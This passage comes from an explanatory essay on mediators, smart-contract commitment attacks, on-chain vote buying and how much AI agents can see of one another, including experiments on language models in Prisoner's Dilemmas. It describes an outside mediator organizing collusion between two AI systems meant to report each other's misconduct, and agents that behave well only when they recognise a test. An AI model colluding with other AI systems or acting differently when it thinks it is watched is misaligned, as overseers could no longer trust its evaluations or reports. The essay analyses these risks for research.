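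The unfair versions also pass stricter tests of stability. For every q up to 2/3, neither player ever does worse by delegating than by acting alone. Joint delegation is also a strong equilibrium, because any outcome that gives player 1 more than 2 − 3q gives player 2 less than 2 + q, so the two would never agree to leave together.

A range of values of q is therefore stable, and the designer's choice among them decides who benefits. A designer who maximizes the total would pick q = 0 in this game, but in another game the largest total may be divided unevenly, so a designer who wants a fair outcome has to include fairness in the rule.

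### Threats that hurt the people who delegate

The disk game is unusually well suited to mediators. When the mediator defects for a lone delegator, it protects that player from a payoff of −1 and also denies the other player any gain. In most games, punishing an outsider also lowers the delegators' own payoffs.

*Mediators and Truthful Voting* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2020) gives an example with three voters who each rank five candidates, *a* to *e*. A candidate earns four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to zero. With honest ballots, *b* wins with 9 points and *a* comes second with 8. Voter 1 prefers *a* and can make *a* win by falsely ranking *b* last. Suppose a mediator casts the ballots of voters 2 and 3, and responds by ranking *e* first on both. Then *e* wins, even though it is the last choice of all three voters. The threat may well keep voter 1 honest, but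 if it fails, the mediator's response hurts the voters it acts for.

Threats also fail against a large enough group. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, and three of five voters agree on a candidate, a mediator voting for the other two can't change the result. Peleg and Procaccia show how to construct voting rules under which honest voting is always a mediated equilibrium, even against groups that deviate together. This is impossible in general without a mediator, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule with three or more possible winners either has a dictator or sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie.

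In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) define a "Punishing Mediator" as one that does as much harm as it can to agents who don't delegate to it, until everyone does. In their example, it runs a restaurant booking platform. If one diner insists on choosing a restaurant themselves, the platform sends everyone else there to crowd that diner out.

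### The Pareto mediator

McAleer and colleagues propose an alternative that makes no threats. Each player submits an ordinary action and says whether the mediator may change it. If at least two players delegate, the mediator then works as follows:

1. It calculates what each delegator would get if everyone's submitted actions went ahead.
2. It holds the non-delegators' actions fixed and looks for new actions for the delegators that leave none of them below that level.
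3. Among these, it picks the combination with the highest total payoff for the delegators.

Suppose both players in the disk game submit "defect" and delegate. Those actions would give each player 0, so the mediator switches both to cooperation and each gets 2. If A had submitted "cooperate" and B "defect", the mediator would have changed nothing, because no other outcome gives B as much as 3. Each player therefore does best to submit "defect" and delegate, and they end up cooperating.

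With two players, delegating an action is never worse than playing the same action directly. McAleer and colleagues also prove that any pure equilibrium in which both players delegate has a total payoff at least as high as that of any pure equilibrium of the original game. With three or more players, delegating an action can be worse than playing it directly.

The Pareto mediator needs as input every player's action, including those of non-delegators, and each delegator's preferences. Its search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. The guarantee covers only delegators, so the mediator may improve their results while making non-delegators worse off.

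Guaranteeing that no delegator is made worse off also does not ensure fairness. If both players would otherwise defect, even the lopsided mediator with q = 2/3 leaves neither of them below 0. The Pareto mediator avoids a lopsided outcome in the disk game only because it maximizes the total, and McAleer and colleagues note that a designer could use a different objective.

They tested both mediators on simple learning programs, which try actions and gradually favor those that earn higher payoffs. In games with random payoffs, the Punishing Mediator could do as well as the Pareto Mediator when there were two players with two actions each. It did worse as they added players or actions, and in games with many actions very few learners delegated to it. It produces a good outcome only when everyone delegates at once, which rarely happens while the learners are still exploring.

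They also built a restaurant game from Yelp reviews in Massachusetts, in which the platform could see predicted ratings but not the diners' private tastes. When the platform was wrong about those tastes, the learners stopped delegating and total payoffs fell back to about their level without a mediator. This is an advantage of voluntary delegation, since a central planner with the same mistaken beliefs would impose its choices anyway, and it did worse in these simulations.

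### Suggestions for large crowds

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) studies what a mediator can do if it may only suggest actions. Players can refuse to take part, and those who take part can ignore the suggestion. Navigation apps work like this. Drivers don't have to use the app and may lie to it to get a better route.

A mediator could collect everyone's preferences, compute an equilibrium and tell each player their part in it. Kearns and colleagues explain why this can fail. A player who stays out or lies may cause the mediator to compute a quite different equilibrium, which that player may prefer.

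They fix this with a version of differential privacy, a technique for hiding any individual's data in a published result. In their version, one player's report can barely change the suggestions everyone else receives. Lying or staying out then barely affects what the others do, and following the suggestion is close to the best reply to their actions.

The method works when the game is large, meaning that no player's action much affects anyone else's payoff. The mediator needs no prior estimate of what players want. In general large games, it must be able to verify the preferences of those who take part. In congestion games, such as choosing among roads that slow down as they fill up, it can rely on unverified reports, because telling the truth is also close to optimal. In both cases, the gain from deviating shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

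This mediator is much less powerful than one that plays for its clients. It finds an approximate equilibrium of the unmodified game, so in a version of the disk game with many players, where defecting always gives a noticeably higher payoff, it would have to suggest that nearly everyone defect. Kearns and colleagues add that the designer doesn't control which equilibrium the method selects, and that strong guarantees about total welfare are computationally infeasible in general.

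### Mediating which agents people deploy

These mediators all act once the agents are in place. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for intervening earlier, when people choose which AI agents to deploy. The best choice of model, prompt or tool often depends on what others deploy, so these choices are themselves a game. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) suggest analyzing this game using the literature on program equilibrium and other commitments.

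They use "mediator" more broadly than Monderer and Tennenholtz did, for something that may remove options, promise payments, recommend choices or control information, but doesn't play for anyone.

In one invented example, two players deploy bargaining agents. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models and player 2 adds the tool, which gives each of them 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool (3.91 for player 1 and 4.23 for player 2). If the platform bans the tool, both still use cheap models in the new equilibrium, which gives them 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but player 2 is slightly worse off.

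Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain with each other. For each pairing of 13 models, they take the average result as the payoff from deploying those two. The only equilibrium of this game pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073. They then calculate the effect of two interventions:

- **A restricted catalogue.** If the platform offers only Google's Gemini models, without Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total rises by about 11%.
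- **Recommendations with vouchers.** If the platform recommends a pair of models and gives discounts when both sides comply, the total rises by about 30%. The discounts cost about 10% of the original total.

No mediator ran in this study (tests with language models come later). The percentages come from a table of past results for models that have since been replaced, and they assume that people settle on an equilibrium. They also depend on exactly which models are left out. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays in the restricted catalogue, there is another equilibrium in which the total is lower than with no restriction. A platform could easily make that mistake, since it would need the full payoff table to know which model to leave out.

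Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets sometimes correct themselves and that bad interventions can do harm, and they call for methods to tell when mediation is worthwhile. They suggest, as one way to address fairness, requiring that nobody lose from the intervention. Their own tool ban would fail that requirement because it lowers player 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85.

### What the mediator sees, and who runs it

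For the disk game, a mediator only needs to know who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that this is rarely enough to make delegation so stable that no group can gain by withdrawing, whatever everyone else does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is essentially the only game where it is enough. In other games, the mediator also has to see the non-delegators' actions before it moves for its clients. A router that carries all the traffic might be able to do that, but a broker who sees only their own clients' orders can't. In some games, including many that involve scheduling jobs on shared machines, even a mediator that sees everything can't provide this stability.

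Competition between mediators creates a different problem, as the disk game shows. Suppose two mediators are available, a fair one (q = 0) and one that favors B (q = 1/2). Each defects for a client whose opponent has not delegated to it, so if A and B choose different mediators, both mediators defect.

| | B uses the fair mediator | B uses the lopsided mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the fair mediator** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
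| **A uses the lopsided mediator** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2.5 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria. If B uses the lopsided mediator, A gets 0.5 by joining B there and 0 by using the fair one. So competition doesn't necessarily eliminate a mediator that treats one side badly. Even if both mediators were fair and identical, A and B would still have to agree on which one to use, much as programmers who rely on exact copies have to agree on a text. The mediators could read each other's code and cooperate when A and B choose different ones, but then each would need to establish what the other will do, as DUPOC does with proofs.

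Pareto mediators lose their guarantee when several operate at once. Each mediator's guarantee depends on the actions of everyone outside its group staying fixed. If another mediator changes some of those actions, a delegator can end up worse off than if nobody had delegated.

The hardest objection is that whoever controls the mediator can favor one player. An owner with a stake in player 2's success can set q just below 2/3, and player 1 will still delegate. Publishing the code lets player 1 see how bad the deal is but doesn't provide a better alternative. Player 1's best chance is to influence the rule before the owner fixes it, or to persuade player 2 to join in switching to another mediator, though player 2 has no reason to agree.

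The owner doesn't have to be the institution's designer, either. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz define a mediator as an interested party who wants to influence a game it doesn't control. Take the earlier case of two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct, with the payoffs of the disk game. Anyone the two systems trust could offer to keep quiet for both if both delegate, and to report on behalf of one if only that one delegates. Delegating would then never be worse for either system than acting alone, and the mediator would have organized the collusion the designer was trying to prevent.

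## Side contracts that defeat a sound mechanism

An outsider can organize collusion by offering to act as a mediator. A participant can also organize it by publishing a side contract, which is a binding, readable commitment about how they will act in the mechanism. Nobody has to delegate anything, because the contract changes the other participants' best choice once they read it.

Designers usually prove a mechanism sound by listing the moves its rules allow and showing that no player gains by departing from the intended ones. On a blockchain, a correct proof of this kind can still mislead, because players can also deploy smart contracts that play for them and take each other's contracts into account. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games with this extra move.

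### Making an empty threat credible

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give an example in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*. Player 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then detonate a nuclear bomb, which would be disastrous for both. Player 1 would like to threaten to detonate the bomb unless player 2 hands over the coin, but once player 2 has kept the coin, player 1 would gain nothing by detonating and would suffer too. Player 2 knows this and keeps the coin. This outcome is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out when the time came.

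Now let player 1 first deploy a contract that detonates the bomb automatically unless the coin arrives. Player 2 hands it over.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach describe a contract as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of moves. A player who deploys a contract removes some of their own later options, and choosing which ones to remove becomes a new move at the start of the game. With one contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first and the other player responds. With two contracts in a two-player game, it is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a response for each commitment the follower might make. Landis and Schwartzbach later used "Stackelberg attack" for a commitment that shifts a game's equilibrium in this way.

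### A first-price auction with two bidders

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10, bidder 2 values it at 9, and both know this. Bidder 1 normally wins by bidding just over 9, which earns bidder 1 about 1 and the seller about 9. But before the auction, bidder 1 publishes this contract:

> If bidder 2 commits to bid 1, bid 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, bid 10.

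If bidder 2 complies, they win a tenth of the time and pay 1, for an average gain of 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 0.8. If they refuse, they can win only by paying at least 10 for something worth 9, so they earn nothing. Bidder 2 therefore complies, bidder 1 earns 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2, and the seller's expected revenue is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

Bidder 2's commitment has to be binding too, because if it only promised to bid 1, it could bid 2.01 and win every time. Bidder 1's contract must also verify that bidder 2 has complied. No program can determine in general what another program will do, so bidder 1 can instead dictate the text that bidder 2 must deploy and have the contract check for an exact match. Exact matching is less fragile here than elsewhere because both sides know what the text has to be.

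Bidder 1 could be much greedier. Suppose that, under the contract, bidder 2 must bid 0.01, and bidder 1 then bids 0 one time in a hundred and 0.02 otherwise. On average, bidder 2 still gains about 0.09 by complying, bidder 1 gets 9.88, and the seller gets 0.02.

### Who commits first

Suppose bidder 2 publishes the same contract first, with the roles reversed. Bidder 2 now threatens to pay 10 for an item worth 9, and the code would place that bid even at a loss. Bidder 1 earns 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 by complying and nothing by refusing.

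If both publish at once, neither has committed to bid 1, so both contracts bid 10 and a coin toss decides the winner.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | about 1 | 0 | about 9 |
| Bidder 1 commits first | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Bidder 2 commits first | 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Both commit at once | 0 | −0.5 | 10 |

So the seller does best when both bidders try to lead. But two players who both try to lead don't always do as badly as these bidders. In a market example from *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024), two players who both adopt the leader's strategy each get 0, which is better than the −0.654 a leader gets when its opponent responds optimally.

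Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model rules out ties by putting the contracts in a fixed order. A blockchain also puts transactions in order, but a bidder may send an irrevocable contract before seeing the rival's. The bidders then race, and whoever orders the transactions can influence who wins.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates why the order of commitments matters with the sealed letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already committed to strike if it orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation then triggers the attack, while forbidding it leaves Britain without a deterrent. If Britain commits first, it can promise not to retaliate provided its enemies make the same promise, and threaten to attack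 them otherwise.

### Auctions for space in a block

Blockchains auction the limited space in each block to people who want their transactions included. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that a bidder can attack these auctions with a milder threat than the one above.

Suppose three bidders with values of 6, 8 and 10 compete for two places. Normally the top two each bid just over 6, and the seller (the validator who proposes the block) collects about 12. Now the bidder with value 10, the leader, offers to bid two tiny units of currency if the others commit to bid one. If either refuses, the leader bids just over 6 as usual. If both accept, the leader is certain of a place and the others each have an even chance of the remaining one.

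The bidder with value 8 gets 4 on average from the lottery, compared with 2 in the normal auction. The bidder with value 6 gets 3 on average instead of nothing. Both comply, even though the leader's only threat is to bid as usual. Either of them can lead a similar attack, though the bidder with value 6 has to threaten to bid just over 8.

| | Value 6 | Value 8 | Value 10 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
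| No contracts | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Value 6 leads | 6 | 4 | 5 | almost 0 |
| Value 8 leads | 3 | 8 | 5 | almost 0 |
| Value 10 leads | 3 | 4 | 10 | almost 0 |

In general there are n bidders, m places and values v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ, and the leader reserves k places (fewer than m) for itself and chosen allies. A bidder with value v who refuses pays about vₙ₋ₘ, the highest losing value, and so gains v − vₙ₋ₘ. A bidder who complies gets a place almost free with probability (m − k)/(n − k). Everyone prefers to comply if

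> vₙ₋ₖ₊₁ / vₙ₋ₘ < (n − k) / (n − m)

In the example with k = 1, the condition is 10/6 < 2, which holds. The attack therefore works when the highest values aren't too far above the middling ones. If a few bidders have very high values and would refuse to gamble, the leader can promise them places and also reserve places for bidders who don't know about the scheme. When values are uniformly distributed and the auction is large, the condition almost certainly holds as long as bidders outnumber places by less than 53%.

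The theorem also covers second-price auctions and EIP-1559, the fee rule Ethereum adopted in 2021. Under EIP-1559, each user pays a base fee, which the network destroys, plus an optional tip to the validator. Roughgarden had shown that when blocks are large, users and the validator can't raise their joint profit through private payments. The attack is consistent with that result because the users gain at the validator's expense.

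Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack is possible but don't report anyone carrying it out. They assume that bidders know roughly what others are willing to pay, that running contracts costs almost nothing, and that bidders are indifferent to risk. Cautious bidders would need a better offer. The threat to Ethereum is also narrower than "most of the revenue" suggests, because bidders can save only on tips, and only when there are more transactions than fit in a block. That is probably uncommon, because the network adjusts the base fee to keep blocks half full on average.

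### Testing whether a mechanism resists

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if side contracts do not change its equilibrium payoffs. For a game G and an ordered list P of distinct players, C_P(G) is the larger game in which those players commit to contracts, in that order, before G starts. G is k-resilient if C_P(G) has the same equilibrium payoffs as G for every list P of k players, and fully resilient if this holds when all the players can commit.

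They apply the test to two published escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In the first, the seller deposits, say, 4 and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file for sale. The buyer, who values the file at 20, deposits the price of 10 plus another 4. The seller sends a file, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. If the buyer rejects it, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint, and whichever party was dishonest loses their deposit. An honest sale leaves the buyer 10 better off.

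The seller can deploy a side contract that sends the right file only if the buyer has committed to reject it, and sends a wrong one otherwise. A buyer who refuses to make this commitment gets a refund and gains nothing, while one who makes it gets the file but loses the deposit, for a gain of 20 − 10 − 4 = 6, so the buyer commits.

The seller receives 10 either way. This counts as an attack only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that otherwise indifferent players prefer to hurt others, so it is weaker evidence of danger than the auction. The second escrow contract sends disputes to an arbiter who is sometimes wrong. A false rejection might then cost the seller money, so the seller no longer wants one, and the contract is fully resilient.

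The first escrow contract withstands a side contract from either party alone but fails when both can commit to side contracts. A designer who tests one committing player at a time would miss this failure. Testing with all players able to commit at once is enough, because Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game resilient with k committing players is also resilient with fewer.

The test is hard to run because a game tree with m nodes can grow to around 2^m nodes when one player gets a contract, and each further contract makes it exponentially larger again. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for two contracts when players can see all earlier moves. They also prove that finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so nobody expects a fast general method to exist. Researchers therefore have to analyze mechanisms one by one. For example, *Optimal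 MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) proves that a game between one impatient buyer and two or more vendors isn't resilient.

A contract in this model can restrict a player's moves inside the game but can't add a payment from outside, so resilience to these contracts doesn't guarantee resilience to bribes.

### Contracts that buy votes

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that uses smart contracts to manage shared funds or software, usually with one vote per token. Suppose a DAO has 10,000 members with one vote each, and a proposal would take 100 from every member and give it to the proposer. A member who thinks their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result expects to lose only 0.10 by voting yes, so they expect to gain if the proposer pays them 1 to do it. The proposer can buy a majority for 5,001 and collect a million, while each member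 who sold a vote loses 99 overall.

In an ordinary election, the law, the secret ballot and mutual distrust all hinder vote buying. The buyer can't see how the seller voted, and the seller can't be sure of being paid. In Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels explain how a smart contract solves both problems. They published working code aimed at CarbonVote, a poll that weighted votes by holdings of ether, Ethereum's currency. Voters lock their ether in the contract, which votes yes with all of it, then returns it with a share of the bribe. Pseudonymous accounts also make prosecution harder.

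Everyone can see how many votes an open contract of this kind has bought, and validators can refuse to process it. A "Dark DAO" avoids both problems by using trusted hardware, chips that can prove remotely which program they are running. Members use a wallet that works normally except that it votes as the buyer wishes, and the buyer's program proves that it will pay them. Outsiders can't tell how many people have joined or whether the scheme exists, so it can disappear unnoticed if it attracts too few members. A losing side could also run one in its opponent's favor to discredit the result.

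The 2018 scheme depended on hardware licensing that Intel was unlikely to grant. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues later built a prototype for attacking Ethereum DAOs, described in *DAO Decentralization* (2023). They regard it as evidence of a realistic future threat, not a current one. They also find that bribery must operate on a large scale once voting power is widely spread.

*Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) reports low voter turnout in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) and finds that holders of large blocks of tokens control 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. A vote buyer would probably find it easier to approach a few of these holders than to recruit thousands of small ones in secret. Some vote buying is open, and *An analysis of the role of vote buying in DAO governance* compares platforms that facilitate it,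 including LobbyFi and Event Horizon.

### Defenses and their costs

Hiding what bidders are willing to pay reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. Wang and Tang (2015), in *Optimal commitments in auctions with incomplete information*, consider two bidders whose private values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Normally each bids half their value and earns 1/6 on average. If one bidder, the leader, publicly commits to bid half the square of their value, the other responds by bidding a third of theirs, and the leader's average earnings rise to about 0.203. The seller's expected revenue falls from 0.33 to about 0.24, a much smaller loss than when values are public. However, the leader can commit only to a bidding rule, which cannot depend on the other bidder's contract.

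Sealing the bids doesn't prevent such conditional deals if bidders can prove what they bid. Bidder 2 wants to prove its bid because the proof earns it the 0.8, and a voter selling a vote wants to prove how they voted for the same reason. Cryptographers therefore designed receipt-free voting systems, in which voters get no proof of how they voted, and coercion-resistant ones, which also withstand a buyer or bully with more power over the voter.

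These systems need a trusted party, or a joint procedure among the voters, to create the voters' secret keys. On an open blockchain, people join whenever they like and make their own keys, so a voter can create a key inside hardware that the buyer's program controls. The Hacking Distributed post concludes that open online voting can resist bribery only if voters also use trusted hardware, which means trusting its manufacturer. Checking identities doesn't help, because a real person with one verified vote can still sell it. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because members can no longer check how their elected delegates voted.

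A designer could also refuse bids and votes from smart contracts. But Landis and Schwartzbach point out that players can make credible commitments through their reputation or by staking money, and a designer has little control over deposits held elsewhere.

A ban would also block useful commitments. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that conditional contracts can sustain efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game, particularly in joint investments where each party puts down a deposit. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) describes a contract for people who supply funds to a blockchain exchange. If the exchange's governors raise their fee above a set level, the contract moves the suppliers' money to a copy of the exchange that doesn't charge that fee. Without the contract, the governors could raise the fee without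 losing suppliers, because no small supplier would leave an exchange that has all the traders. Hajjar calls the contract an attack, which it is for the governors, though the suppliers might reasonably consider it protection.

Replacing the mechanism also has drawbacks. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that blockchains might use lotteries for block space when users' values are similar. With values of 6, 8 and 10 and two places, a lottery produces an average total value of 16, compared with 18 for the auction, and raises no revenue. It would also encourage users to submit the same request many times, unless each entry cost something. For voting, Daian and his coauthors recommend treating blockchain votes as non-binding signals. A bought vote then does less harm, but somebody else has to make the decision, and a briber can approach them instead.

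## How much agents should be allowed to see of one another

Side contracts and proof-based programs both depend on what each party can see of the others, which the designer can often partly control. A marketplace for AI agents could publish every agent's code, reveal only which company's model each agent runs on, or reveal nothing. Most results so far assume that programs can read each other completely or not at all, but most real cases lie in between.

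### Describing partial visibility

Duclaux and colleagues describe what a program learns about its opponent with a transparency map. The map takes the opponent's program and returns a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The player's program receives this list instead of the opponent's code. If Σ is the set of allowed programs, player i's map τᵢ turns each program in Σ into a probability distribution over Σ. Players can still read each other's code if the map always puts 100% on the right program, but they are playing the ordinary game if it returns the same list whatever the opponent submits.

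A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain list. In this model, it adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution parameter. If the list is "60% DUPOC, 40% a program that always defects", a copy of DUPOC with α = 0.5 cooperates, and one with α = 0.8 defects.

DUPOC loses its main guarantee under this rule. If the map returns that same list when the opponent is the program that always defects, the copy with caution 0.5 still cooperates and gets −1.

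### Changes that the other side can't see

A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit, any list it receives and any action, they could instead submit a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game.

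The disk game shows why. Suppose A's and B's programs both cooperate, and A switches to a lookalike that defects. B's program receives the same list as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation therefore isn't an equilibrium, which leaves only mutual defection.

Whether the information a designer reveals is about behavior matters more than how much the designer reveals. Publishing each program's author and programming language would achieve nothing here, because the same author can write both cooperating and defecting programs in the same language.

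Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing. Suppose B sees only how A's agent behaved in 1,000 test cases. A can submit an agent that cooperates in those cases and defects in all others, and B will see a perfect record. Another 1,000 tests won't help if the agent can recognize them too. Testing deters this only if the agent can't tell a test from the real interaction. This is why researchers worry about evaluation awareness, the ability of AI models to notice when they are being tested.

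The theorem doesn't cover cases where some changes are visible and others aren't. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether revealing more always supports at least as much cooperation. It may not, because a more informative list can also change what the programs do.

### A sharp threshold

They studied the cases in between using eight programs and the disk game's payoffs. Two programs each take a fixed action, and two are DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four simulate the opponent against a simple test program and respond to the result. For example, one takes the action its opponent would take against an unconditional cooperator.

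They calculated every equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. They also simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of the programs. In these simulations, programs that earn more than average become more common. When programs can identify each other exactly, there are equilibria with full cooperation, with full defection, and with mutual cooperation 61% of the time. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

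They then blurred the programs' view in two ways. Behavioral signals treat programs as similar if they act alike against most of the eight, while syntactic signals treat programs as similar if their code differs by only a few edits. In both cases, the list spreads its probability over programs similar to the true opponent. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. A level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as three equally likely candidates.

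With behavioral signals and caution set to 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
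| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need to see more of one another to cooperate fully, and at caution 1 they need certainty. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population ended there once full cooperation was possible. Below that threshold, nearly all populations settled on defection. In three narrow ranges of behavioral transparency, populations never settled, and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time.

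### What the threshold depends on

The jump in payoffs is sharp partly because each program can only cooperate or defect, so payoffs change only when some program's total crosses its caution level. Agents that respond gradually to what they see might not show any jump.

The programs also use their lists rather crudely. The true opponent always has the highest probability on the list, because every program is more similar to itself than to any other. A program that used only the top entry would identify its opponent at any transparency above zero. None of the eight does this, so the thresholds reflect the programs' decision rule, not the limits of what an agent could infer.

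The experiment covers one game and a small set of programs the researchers chose. They tried other sets only under full transparency. Adding two programs built to defect specifically against DUPOC or CUPOD reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%, and adding two more proof-based programs brought it back to 100%.

The results also depend on the convention that disputed proof searches fail, which determines what DUPOC does against two of the other seven programs. If those searches succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. More cautious programs also have cooperative equilibria at some low levels of transparency, separated by ranges with no such equilibria.

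The general finding, that seeing more made cooperation easier, is more believable than any of the specific numbers.

### A single number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduce the information much further. Each agent sees only one number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand.

In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and the player's agent cooperates if the reported difference is no larger than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate, and in the disk game each player gets 2.

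If A lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect slightly more often, the gap becomes 0.1, so A's agent defects 20% of the time and B's defects 10% of the time. A gains 1 each time their own agent defects and loses 3 each time B's does. On average, A gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so the change leaves A worse off. But any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also stable, and if both players choose 0.5, their agents cooperate only half the time.

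Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents who see only a single number for how much their programs differ can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents who read each other's code in full, given a suitable measure of difference. These include outcomes that heavily favor one player, but only under rather contrived measures. If no program counts as more similar to a given program than its own copy does, and a few further conditions hold, the best equilibria of games like the disk game give both players equal payoffs, which full mutual reading does not guarantee.

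Finding these equilibria is harder than proving they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation pays −1 and full defection pays −5. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practiced against copies of itself and against random networks. The networks reached partial cooperation in 26 of these 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8.

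### Telling language models how alike they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested similarity signals on nine language models. They had each model play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for points (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). In the prompt, they told the model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own and that the other agent knew this too. They collected ten answers from each model at each value of X from 0 to 100, in steps of ten.

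Suppose the other agent makes the same choice as you with probability s and otherwise defects. Your average payoff is then 2s if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. This reasoning is controversial because your choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice. It holds under evidential decision theory, since your choice is still evidence about what a similar agent will do, but not under causal decision theory, which recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

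Kundu and colleagues turn the idea into an equilibrium concept. A strategy that everyone plays is a b-similarity equilibrium if nobody gains by switching, assuming each other player would make the same switch with probability b. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1, everyone plays whichever strategy is best if all players adopt it. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b exceeds 1/2.

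Six of the nine models roughly followed this pattern. They always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and kept cooperating at higher scores. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, then returned to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed cooperation and defection across all scores.

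Kundu and colleagues ran most of their follow-up tests on five of the models. When they increased the benefit of cooperation so that the calculation favored it from 20% or even 10% similarity, the three models that had followed the pattern began cooperating at correspondingly lower similarity. But in a three-player game, only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates. Wording also mattered, since Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% difference when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference rather than similarity.

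Kundu and colleagues attributed the score to one of ten sources, including tests of moral reasoning, expert knowledge and personality, as well as random die rolls and coin tosses. Cooperation was about the same in nearly every case. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored the random scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100%.

In another test, the models played each other using real scores. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, it was usually low, and the average payoff was 1.02, barely above mutual defection. When the models instead judged how similar they were by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62. With scores based on moral questions, it was about 1.73. Tewolde acknowledges in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*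 that cooperation of this kind can be "poorly grounded".

A benchmark score is also easy to exploit, because it describes only how an agent answers the benchmark. The agent's owner can leave those answers unchanged and add an instruction to defect whenever the agent plays for points. This deviation is undetectable from the score, so cooperation based on the score isn't stable among owners who choose their agents' instructions. The number in Oesterheld and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it measures the decision the agents are about to make, but someone would have to measure that reliably.

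### Cooperation or collusion

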